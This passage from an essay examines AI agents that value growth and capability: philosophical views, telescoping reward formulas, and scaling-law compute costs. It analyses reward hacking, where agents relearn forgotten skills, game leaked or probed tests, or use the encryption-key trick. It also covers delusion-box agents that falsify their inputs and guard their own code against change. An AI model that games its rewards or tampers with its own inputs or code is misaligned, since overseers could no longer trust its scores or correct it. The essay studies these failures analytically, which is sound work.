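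Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gives this some support, since minor changes to the machine left the results of a practical version of the test qualitatively the same. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but add that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

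So nobody is likely to define intelligence by accident in a way that ranks doing nothing highest. But what a company wants from a translator differs from what a chess club wants from an opponent by much more than a minor change to a machine. "Make paperclips" is also vague about whether plastic ones count. Any reasonable definition of a paperclip would still lead to a similar factory, whereas agents built to different reasonable lists of tasks could have hardly any skills in common.

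Capability also depends on having goals to achieve. Every environment in the formula has its own reward, because Legg and Hutter can't measure how well an agent achieves goals without giving it some. They remark that the intelligence of an agent with no objective would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. An agent can still value skill for its own sake, much as people enjoy chess puzzles without caring about the pieces, but it needs problems to solve, and someone has to decide which problems count.

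### Growth that leaves room for more growth

Perhaps the agent should value the ability to learn, and leave open what it learns. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar idea from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". By that standard, a young child might be as intelligent as an adult who knows far more. Others count what an agent already knows, and Legg and Hutter think this disagreement is about time. An agent that can solve a problem at once may have met it before, and an agent with unlimited time might solve it by trying every possible answer. Comparing two learners therefore requires a deadline as well as a set of tasks.

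In 1920 the American philosopher John Dewey called growth the only moral end. He thought of qualities such as honesty and health as directions in which a life can keep improving, and he distrusted fixed ends because anyone who reached one would have nothing left to grow towards. Critics objected that a burglar can also grow, by getting better at burglary, and that Dewey therefore had to specify the direction of growth too.

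Dewey, in *Experience & Education* (1938), accepts that practice can produce a highly expert burglar, but replies that one has to look at how this affects the person's growth in general. Growth in one direction meets his standard only if it leads to further growth and doesn't cut the person off from chances to develop in other directions. He leaves readers to apply this to the burglar and takes his own examples mostly from education. Drill can give pupils an automatic skill but leave them less able to deal with new situations. A child who learns to read, however, gains access to a whole new environment.

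Suppose one upgrade raises an AI translator's score from 0.4 to 0.9 but freezes its code for good, and another raises the score only to 0.5 but leaves the translator able to learn. An agent that considered only its score after the upgrade would choose the first, whereas Dewey's test favours the second because it allows further growth.

It is less clear that the test rules out burglary. Prison would close off many opportunities, but mainly for burglars who get caught. A successful burglar might study locks, electronics and architecture, and pay for a university degree with the proceeds. To show that burglary holds back growth in general, Dewey would have to compare the opportunities it opens with those it closes. Respectable careers also open some opportunities and close others. Dewey observes that anyone who becomes a teacher, lawyer, physician or stockbroker becomes more responsive to some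 surroundings and relatively immune to others.

Adding up such gains and losses again requires weights. Counting every opportunity equally is also a choice of weights. Measuring an agent's empowerment in a maze involves a similar choice, because it means counting the squares the agent can reach regardless of what is in them.

Dewey has a better answer to the burglar. He holds that all human experience is ultimately social, and he prefers democracy because it gives more people a better quality of experience. On that view, the losses of the burglar's victims count too. But quality of experience and fairness to other people are values that Dewey adds to growth, and an agent that wanted only its own growth would have no reason to share them. Without them, his test rules out directions that would prevent further growth, but gives such an agent no way to choose among the rest.

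### Land's "will-to-think"

The philosopher Nick Land denies that growth needs a purpose from outside. His essays appeared on the blog Xenosystems and later in a book of the same name, which Jessica Taylor discusses in *book review xenosystems* (2024). Land starts from Omohundro's list of drives, which most writers treat as means. In a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes." He argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful means, such as the taste for sweetness, which began as a way of getting calories. Intelligence improves every other means as well as itself, so Land concludes that intelligence improving itself is the end they all lead to.

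Land also adapts a familiar thought experiment in which Gandhi, who opposes killing, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might change his values in ways he could not foresee before taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. Someone who refuses it is ranking a fixed value above intelligence, and Land holds that no one can defend this ranking by argument, because arguing already means trusting thought to decide.

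That last step doesn't work. Gandhi can treat the pill as a gamble, and weigh the good that a cleverer Gandhi might do against the risk that he would stop caring about peace. He needs thought to make the decision, but that doesn't mean he must make it for the sake of thought.

### The argument from selection

A more modest version of Land's view avoids this difficulty. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace grants that a superintelligence need not share human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible. The post argues that when self-improving agents compete in complicated environments, those whose goals lead directly to more intelligence, more options and better models of the world will tend to win.

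A paperclip maker is at a disadvantage because it has to do work that its rivals don't. It has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after it learns that the goal was an accident of training, and turn down changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Lumpenspace expects useful means to "harden into ends" over time.

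How much this burden matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose a growth agent's resources increase by 10% a year, and a paperclip maker's by 9.9%. If they start with equal resources, the growth agent is only about 10% ahead after a century, but has two and a half times as much after a thousand years. A paperclip maker that gained control of everything in the first century could end the competition before the difference mattered. Lumpenspace treats this as the crux, and replies that even an agent without rivals has to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully model. Those are good reasons to stay intelligent, but a paperclip maker could do all of it to make more paperclips.

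Competition may not favour an agent that values growth for its own sake, either. In the earlier translation example, the growth agent used all its hours on itself, while the translator had 125 left. In a contest, the translator could use those hours to copy itself or defend its machines. One commenter on the post pointed to ants, which do very well without much intelligence, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

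Others in the discussion made the point in terms of energy: thinking uses energy, so once there are no new energy sources left to discover, whatever copies itself with the least thought may win. Defenders of the post replied that intelligence has so far helped obtain more energy than it uses, citing humans as an example. Both sides could be right about different periods, with intelligence being an advantage while there is still a lot to discover and a disadvantage afterwards.

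Even if selection does favour agents that keep improving themselves, that wouldn't make improvement their final goal, because selection acts on what agents do. A paperclip maker that plans to improve itself for a million years and then make paperclips competes just as well during that time as an agent whose final goal is improvement. Lumpenspace accepts that agents can seek knowledge and resources without valuing them for their own sake, but bets that valuing them only as means is less likely to survive reflection and repeated self-modification.

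The evidence for this bet is an analogy with people. The post argues that simple drives tend to broaden as intelligence increases, as when an urge to explore the next valley grew into a project to map the radiation left over from the early universe. But it also mentions birth control, monasteries and people who ruin their lives over chess. These examples suggest that intelligent creatures can come to pursue things that are far from what selection favours and have little to do with becoming more intelligent.

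Intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, but that doesn't make it an end either. Money is useful for nearly every plan, which is enough to explain why almost everyone wants some. A miser wants money for its own sake, so Land is right that a means can turn into an end, but most people want it for their plans. Wanting something as a means looks the same as wanting it as an end until the thing stops being useful, as the sea squirt's brain does.

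In part of the LessWrong exchange, the two sides were discussing different claims. Some critics said that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds someone could design, and that they had never thought all goals equally likely to emerge from competition. Lumpenspace's prediction is still worth testing, and the post lists results that would count against it, including capable models that keep their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes, and intelligence-seeking agents that routinely lose to agents with narrow goals.

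Even if the prediction came true, the winners would not be pursuing growth alone. An agent can become more intelligent in endless ways, such as by learning more of any branch of mathematics, and with finite resources it has to choose among them. In lumpenspace's account, the choice is settled by competition. The skills that spread are those that help an agent survive and beat its rivals, so how much each skill matters depends on the environments the agent actually meets. Whether agents got better at trading or at theft, for example, would depend on which one they mainly used to compete.

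## Can an agent score growth without growing?

Suppose the designers have decided which skills count, and have a measure that gives the agent a level of capability, C_t, at each step t. The simplest growth goal rewards the agent at each step for its gain since the step before, C_t − C_(t−1). Over four steps the gains add up to:

(C_1 − C_0) + (C_2 − C_1) + (C_3 − C_2) + (C_4 − C_3) = C_4 − C_0

Each level in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The same happens over any number of steps, T:

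sum of all gains = C_T − C_0

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. A translator that starts at 40 points and finishes at 70 earns 30 in total, whether it improves steadily, drops to 10 and recovers, or learns everything on the last day. Since the agent can't change its starting level, rewarding growth this way favors the same plan as rewarding its final level of capability.

The agent has no preference about how it gains a skill. Copying a finished skill from another system would score as much as working it out over many years. But the agent can't score anything overall unless it ends up more capable than it started.

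### What discounting changes

Many growth goals, including Csaky's, discount later rewards by a factor γ, and the levels in between then no longer cancel completely. For an agent with no last step, and with capability that can't rise without limit, the total becomes:

g_1 + γg_2 + γ²g_3 + … = (1 − γ)(C_1 + γC_2 + γ²C_3 + …) − C_0

Here g_t is the gain at step t. The weights on the levels, (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on, add up to 1. A discounting agent therefore maximises a weighted average of its capability over its whole life, with the most weight on the early steps.

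Suppose γ is 0.9 and the translator can take only one of two courses. A quick course adds 10 points at the first step, and a slow one adds 20 at the tenth. The quick course is worth 10 to the agent and the slow one 20 × 0.9⁹, or about 7.7, so the agent takes the quick course and ends up less capable than if it had taken the slow one. It can also score for growth that doesn't last. If it gains 10 points at the first step and loses them at the eleventh, it scores about 6.5 despite finishing where it began. Repeating this cycle can't score more than the 10 it would get by keeping the points, because its total score is a weighted average of its levels and can't exceed the highest of them.

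This kind of discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, at least keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time. Looks (2010) notes in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* that no other kind does, and that people discount a reward r at a delay of t roughly as r/(1 + t). Someone who discounts that way, offered 10 points at one step or 15 at the next, will prefer the 15 when the 10 is five steps away but take the 10 once it is available immediately. A growth agent built like this would repeatedly plan to study something difficult, then settle for something easy.

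Designers who reward growth only to guide an agent towards some other task can cancel the effect of discounting. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied rewards based on the difference between two levels of a quantity they call a potential. If C is the potential, the reward at each step is γC_t − C_(t−1), and the discounted sum over an endless life is −C_0 whatever the agent does. Adding this reward to the task's own reward therefore leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Any other addition, apart from simple rescaling, may lead the agent to do worse at the task unless the designers know more about its environment.

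Researchers have used this result in teaching and exploration. In *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), one program learns to train another, and its basic reward depends on how soon the student reaches a set standard. Adding the student's performance gain at each step to that reward helped the teacher learn a more effective policy without changing which policy was best. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert any curiosity bonus into a form that an agent with an optimal policy can't exploit.

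This remedy doesn't help when growth is the agent's only goal. If the discounted total is −C_0 whatever the agent does, becoming a superb translator scores the same as doing nothing.

### Forgetting and relearning

The gains telescope only if the agent also loses reward when its capability falls. A designer might want to leave the losses out, because learners often get worse for a while when they try a new method, and a penalty could discourage them from trying. The reward at each step is then the gain, or zero if there is none.

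Suppose an AI has two saved versions of itself. Version A scores 70 on a test and version B scores 60, and the AI can switch between them at will.

| Step | Version running | Score | Reward if losses count | Reward if losses don't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 70 | | |
| 1 | B | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 70 | +10 | 10 |
| 3 | B | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 70 | +10 | 10 |
| Total after 4 steps | | | 0 | 20 |
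| Total after 1,000 steps | | | 0 | 5,000 |

If 100 is the highest possible score, the AI could earn at most 30 by improving, so it does far better by forgetting and relearning the same things forever. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because with a discount factor γ of 0.99, endless forgetting and relearning is still worth about 497.

Something similar happened when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account as an example of a problem that a reward based on differences in potential would fix. Each lap brings the bicycle back to the same distance from the goal,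 so a lap would earn nothing if lost progress were subtracted.

Designers who don't want to penalize temporary setbacks could instead reward only new personal records. The total reward would equal the agent's best score so far minus its starting score, and switching between versions A and B would earn nothing. But the agent would have no reason to keep a skill once it had set the record.

### A test the agent cannot touch

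The gains also have to be measured the same way every time. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out what this requires for agents that learn to predict. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. Their remedy is a test they call a sealed audit. Its questions come from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the agent's training, and the agent can't select, distort or inspect them. The agent sees only the scores that an approved procedure releases.

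If E(θ) is the average loss of model θ on the test, so that a lower number is better, the reward at step t is:

r_t = E(θ_(t−1)) − E(θ_t)

The rewards telescope to E(θ_0) − E(θ_T), the true improvement on the test. If the loss can't fall below some minimum, the total reward is also limited. Random material has such a minimum (1 bit per toss for a fair coin), so, like the random lamp, it can't keep producing reward.

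A real test has a limited number of questions, so a model's score on it may differ from its true ability. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could become. The agent's first score may understate its ability by Δ and its last may overstate it by Δ, so its total reward can exceed its true improvement by at most 2Δ. The number of steps doesn't change this bound, because the intermediate scores cancel when the gains are added up.

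When the agent has N possible models to choose from, and a test of n independently drawn questions, a standard result gives:

Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

R is the range of possible losses and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With losses from 0 to 4.6, 8,000 possible models, 200 questions and a 5% chance of failure, 2Δ is at most 1.64. Four times as many questions would halve this limit. Mittal and Gupta measured almost exactly this rate of decrease in their experiments, and they checked the core of the theory in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

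The main experiment used puzzles in which a model has to work out how one grid of coloured cells becomes another. The model could practise on 24 families of learnable puzzles and 8 of pure noise. A scheduling program chose what to practise next according to a reward, and most conditions differed only in this reward. Each condition ran 20 times, with 5,000 training steps per run.

| How the scheduler chose | Accuracy on the cells that matter | Share of practice spent on noise |
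|---|---|---|
| Progress on the sealed test | 0.387 | 22% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50% |
| Novelty, judged by a fixed random network (RND) | 0.371 | 25% |
| Prediction error in features linked to actions (ICM) | 0.347 | 18% |
| At random | 0.376 | 25% |
| Learnable puzzles only | 0.391 | 0% |

The agent practiced on noise most when it was rewarded for prediction error, as the random lamp example suggests. Rewarding progress on the sealed test worked best of the rewards, but only slightly better than choosing at random, and the agent still spent more than a fifth of its practice on noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the sealed-test reward helps an agent avoid the known trap of practicing on noise than that it speeds up learning much.

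The researchers then broke the conditions one at a time. When a model alternated between two states and was rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses, it collected 1.42 units of reward while its test score got worse by 0.07. Scoring the model on its own stream of training data had a larger effect. The model made about 29 or 30 units of progress on that stream, roughly 40 times the 0.7 units it made on the sealed test. When the stream was most biased, the reward stayed positive while the true score fell slightly.

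A model can improve at what it is practising while getting worse at everything else, and a score based on current practice leaves out the losses. Csaky's reward has a similar weakness because it scores each update on later observations, which the agent's actions help determine.

Test questions can also leak. Mittal and Gupta trained one model on a test of 24 questions. It appeared to improve by 2.39, but it got worse by 1.50 on new questions. In another experiment, an attacker never saw the 200 test questions but received a score for each of 8,000 attempts. It kept whatever raised the score, and it succeeded in all 20 runs. The gap between its apparent and real progress was 3.24, while the theory allows 1.64 for chance.

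Four ways of releasing less information stopped the attack. Rounding the scores, releasing a score only once, and releasing a new score only when it clearly beat the previous best each reduced the gap to zero. Scoring every attempt on a fresh selection of questions reduced it to 1.37. Making the test bigger also worked, since the attacker always won against tests of up to 800 questions but never against tests of 3,200 or more.

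Even a properly sealed test can reward something other than new skill. In one experiment, researchers adjusted how confident a model was in its answers without changing the answers themselves. Its loss changed, but its accuracy stayed the same. Better calibrated confidence improves prediction, but it wouldn't help a designer who wanted an AI to solve more puzzles.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot alter the test, and provides no way to ensure this. An agent that could replace the questions with easier ones, or edit the recorded scores, could get the highest score the system allows without learning anything. A growth goal gives the agent a motive to tamper whenever that takes less effort than learning, and tampering may become easier as its abilities grow.

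Keeping the test fixed also limits how much growth it can reward. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible loss, further learning earns no reward. Designers could then switch to a harder test, but the gains on the two tests would not form one telescoping sum. Suppose the agent would start the new test with 40 points out of 100. If it first discarded some skills that the old test didn't measure, it might start with 20 and have 20 more points to gain. Designers could prevent this by running the new test from the beginning without telling the agent, but they would have to decide years in advance what the agent should eventually be good at.

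### The encryption key

Schmidhuber's compression progress has no fixed test. The agent's measure is its own record, and the record keeps growing. Adding up his formula over the agent's life gives:

total reward = bits each new observation took up on arrival − bits the whole record takes up at the end

The agent can raise this total by getting better at compression, or by collecting observations that take up a lot of space when they arrive and very little later.

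Schmidhuber presented the idea on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. In the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised an objection that he later recounted in a 2016 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He granted that science compresses observations, but argued that an agent could earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key.

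Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key that the agent doesn't know. The output looks random, so the agent needs a million bits to record it. When the device reveals the key, the agent needs only the key, a description of the encryption method and the instruction "a million ones". If that takes 5,000 bits, the agent earns 995,000, about a thousand times the 960 bits it earned for understanding the alternating lamp. The device can then pick a new key and start again.

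Counting losses doesn't help, because there are none. Every reward is for a real reduction in the space the record needs. The agent does learn each time, but only an arbitrary number that its own device generated. A sealed test would stop the trick, since knowing old keys wouldn't improve the agent's score on questions about physics or translation. But Schmidhuber's agent is supposed to learn from whatever it meets, without anyone choosing the questions.

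Yudkowsky thinks the exchange shows how easily designers miss the real maximum of a goal. They think of science and art because people value those ways of compressing data, but a capable AI searches far more options. Combining curiosity with external rewards, as Schmidhuber intended, would help only if those rewards were large enough to compete with a million bits per key.

Steve Rayhawk proposed an earlier form of the objection in 2009, and Looks analyses it. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that expands a small random number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. In Rayhawk's version, a seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, so a 30-bit seed produces about a billion bits. An agent that can't find the seed has to store the whole sequence. Once it looks up the seed, it can replace the sequence with the seed and the generator program.

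Looks finds that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, it never needs anyone to reveal the seed. It can store the first few dozen bits of the sequence, along with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces those bits. That description is about as short as one containing the seed, so learning the seed saves almost no space.

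The reward is also small under Schmidhuber's variant, where halving the running time is worth one bit. Trying all the seeds takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, and seeing the seed removes the need to search. The saving is only about log₂ n bits, or about five bits for a 30-bit seed.

But the agent has to be able to run the search, or at least to know that it would work. Compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every seed when n is large. Those agents would again get the full reward. More computing power doesn't remove the problem, because each extra bit in the seed doubles the work of searching. An agent that becomes a thousand times faster can make the trick work again by using seeds ten bits longer.

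Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, make the role of computing time in compression progress explicit. They consider the shortest program that can reproduce a record within r steps. As r increases, the program can get shorter, and each drop in length is a discovery that that much computation makes possible. For an encrypted stream, the length would stay the same until r was large enough to search for the key. If the device reveals the key, the same drop becomes available almost at once.

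Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a way to predict which data will lead to progress before an agent spends resources learning from it. They prove that, averaged over their mathematical model of possible data, the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one. That would correctly lead an agent to give up on most streams that look random. It would be little protection against the encryption device, because an agent that built the device would know that the key was coming. They also consider the most interesting kind of new object to be one that makes an agent's existing record much shorter, as a newly revealed key would.

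The paper envisages systems that endlessly generate their own tasks and data and learn from them, without people filtering the material. Such an agent could make encrypted streams for itself whenever it liked. Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that pseudorandom sequences earn no reward and books or pictures of faces earn some. Looks admits that this is less elegant. Someone also has to choose the weights, as with the universal measure of intelligence.

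### Control over one's own inputs

An agent that could change what it observes would not need to build an encryption device. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors, allows this. The agent writes a program for the box, and the box passes on whatever observations the program produces. The box represents anything a capable AI might do to its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would do with it.

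A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It can do this even when it is unsure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds for an average reward of 0.5. Sealing the test would not stop this agent, because it could leave the test alone and change the score it observes.

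A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by what it observes and prefers to reach it early, so it programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce something perfectly predictable. Neither agent sees the real world while it does this. The second case shows a problem with defining capability as accurate prediction of one's own observations, since the agent gets a perfect score by making its observations trivial to predict.

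The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing new from the box's observations, because it wrote the program that produces them and already knows what they will be. The box also hides the real world, where observations could rule out many more hypotheses. The agent may use the box occasionally, but it has no reason to keep using it.

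Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not theorems, and two of their assumptions are important for the knowledge-seeking agent. The first is that the environments contain no true randomness. If the box could produce random flickers, an agent rewarded for surprise would have a reason to watch them, as it would watch the random lamp. The second is that the agent has unlimited computing power, which also removes most of the reward from Rayhawk's trick. An agent with limited computing power can write a program without knowing its output, so it could fill the box with the results of long calculations and be surprised by them for as long as it liked.

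So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's code inside the world, where other things can read and change it, so that the agent can in effect die. For comparison, they add a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" considers a simplified case in which an agent can falsify its reward and still receive accurate information about the world. It shows that the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like the best survival agent. The agent can guarantee itself the maximum reward for as long as its code is intact, so it only has to guard against changes to the code, and the accurate information lets it watch for threats.

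The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because the box replaces the information they need to stay safe. The goal-seeking agent might try to make itself safe before switching on the box, for example by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The prediction-seeking agent risks an error every time it looks at the real world, but it can't see danger coming unless it looks.

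An agent that wants only to survive can also stop learning. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one action deletes the agent's program for one step, then restores it. The survival agent eventually stops taking that action, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more cautious too, since it can't choose what to investigate if something has replaced its code. But staying alive isn't enough for it, because it gains nothing more from a safe place with nothing left to learn.

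## How much compute and energy does further capability cost?

The AI translator example used a made-up square-root curve for diminishing returns. Researchers have measured the curve for real language models, and returns diminish much faster. The compute such an AI needs to become more capable depends on this measured curve and on how far better methods can shift it.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text by adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters. Its loss is the same kind of measure of prediction error as in Csaky's formula, averaged over the tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law. When compute was the limit, and they divided it well between the size of the model and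 the amount of training, the loss was:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of about 3%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from this trend, but they pointed out that it must level off before the loss reaches zero.

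Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain even if the model predicted the text as well as possible. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from training it on too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can only use a larger model if it trains on less text. With the best balance of the two, the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

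| | Exponent 0.05, whole loss | Exponent 0.154, loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left after 10 times the compute | 89% | 70% |
| Left after 1,000 times the compute | 71% | 35% |
| Compute needed to halve it | about 1 million times | about 90 times |
| Compute needed to halve it twice | about 1 trillion times | about 8,100 times |

The two results are closer than they look, because one is about halving the whole loss and the other is about halving only the part above the floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.7 and the floor is 1.8. Ninety times the compute brings the loss down to 2.25, and 8,100 times brings it to about 2.03, but no amount brings it to 1.35, half the starting loss, because that is below the floor. At the start only a third of the loss lies above the floor, so an exponent of 0.154 on that third looks like an exponent of about 0.05 on the whole. The figure of ninety is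 rough. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and questioned the fitted constants.

The first three columns of the table below are Hoffmann and colleagues' projections for a lab that makes the best use of its compute. The last column calculates energy use from the number of operations, assuming a machine that does a trillion operations per joule, a round number chosen for illustration.

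| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Energy (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.03 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 160 |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 35,000 |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.6 million |

A model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much training text, so the compute and energy needed to train it rise about a hundredfold. More efficient chips would reduce every figure in the last column by the same factor.

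These figures cover only training, but developers also use compute every time a model runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss within a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

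### From loss to test scores

A model's skill doesn't improve in proportion to its loss, and a small cut in loss can come with a large gain on a test. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), by 0.79. By that estimate, a model that scores 50% would score 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times.

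The gains in that example shrink partly because nobody can score more than 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this limit by estimating capability on a common scale, and finds that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If ten times the compute adds one unit, a hundred times adds two and a thousand times adds three. If methods don't change, equal yearly gains therefore require multiplying compute by the same factor every year.

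On the exam Mertens and colleagues studied, the best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best model of the first. They attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Their data end in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 was the top scorer, so we can learn little from them about the reasoning models that have since taken the lead.

### Better methods

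Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that a lab can make a more capable model without using more compute. Their model Chinchilla used as much training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, a modest improvement in method can save a lot of compute. If the loss above the floor is A × C^(−0.154), a method that lowers A by 10% reduces the loss as much as doubling the compute, because 0.9^(−1/0.154) is about 2. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that near-term improvements will mostly come from lowering coefficients such as A. In their view, these depend on details of the data and design, while general features of today's language models fix the exponents. Improving a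 coefficient lowers the curve without making it steeper, so the next tenfold increase in compute still leaves 70% of the loss above the floor. Liu and Gore hope that studying why the exponents take these values will lead to designs with better ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more cautious about the exponents. It treats scaling laws as descriptions of the measured range, with slopes that can differ from one setting to another.

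Better methods also lower prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

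Part of the fall therefore does not come from better methods. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at models that anyone may run, where competition leaves little room for a premium, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an improvement of about 3-fold a year. At that rate, a task that takes 1,000 hours of computing today would take about four hours in five years.

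Methods have also sped up capability growth in the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

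But reasoning at length also uses more compute. On the PhD-level science exam, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending per test. They found a much weaker link in mathematics and software engineering. Redwood Research found that the length of the tasks AIs can complete doubled about every three months, whether the limit on spending was strict or loose. That suggests most of this progress didn't depend on paying more per task, although the AIs may have succeeded mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length.

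### Why demand for compute keeps rising

If a company needs an AI that can sort its mail, and the price of that level of skill falls 13-fold, the company can spend a thirteenth as much. A lab that wants the most capable model it can get is in a different position. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and a new method makes every operation worth m operations under the old method:

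capability = k × log(m × C) = k × log m + k × log C

The method adds k × log m to capability once. The second term doesn't change, so ten times the compute still adds as much capability as it did without the method. The lab therefore has just as much reason to buy chips, even though it is now more capable.

While the price of a given benchmark score was falling, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

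Energy use can rise even as chips become more efficient. If a lab performs four times as many operations each year, and its chips perform 1.5 times as many per joule each year, its energy use grows about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growing compute as the key to progress and extends present trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade. A shortage of any of these could slow AI progress, but Epoch AI thinks developers can probably overcome each one.

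### Could progress continue on fixed hardware?

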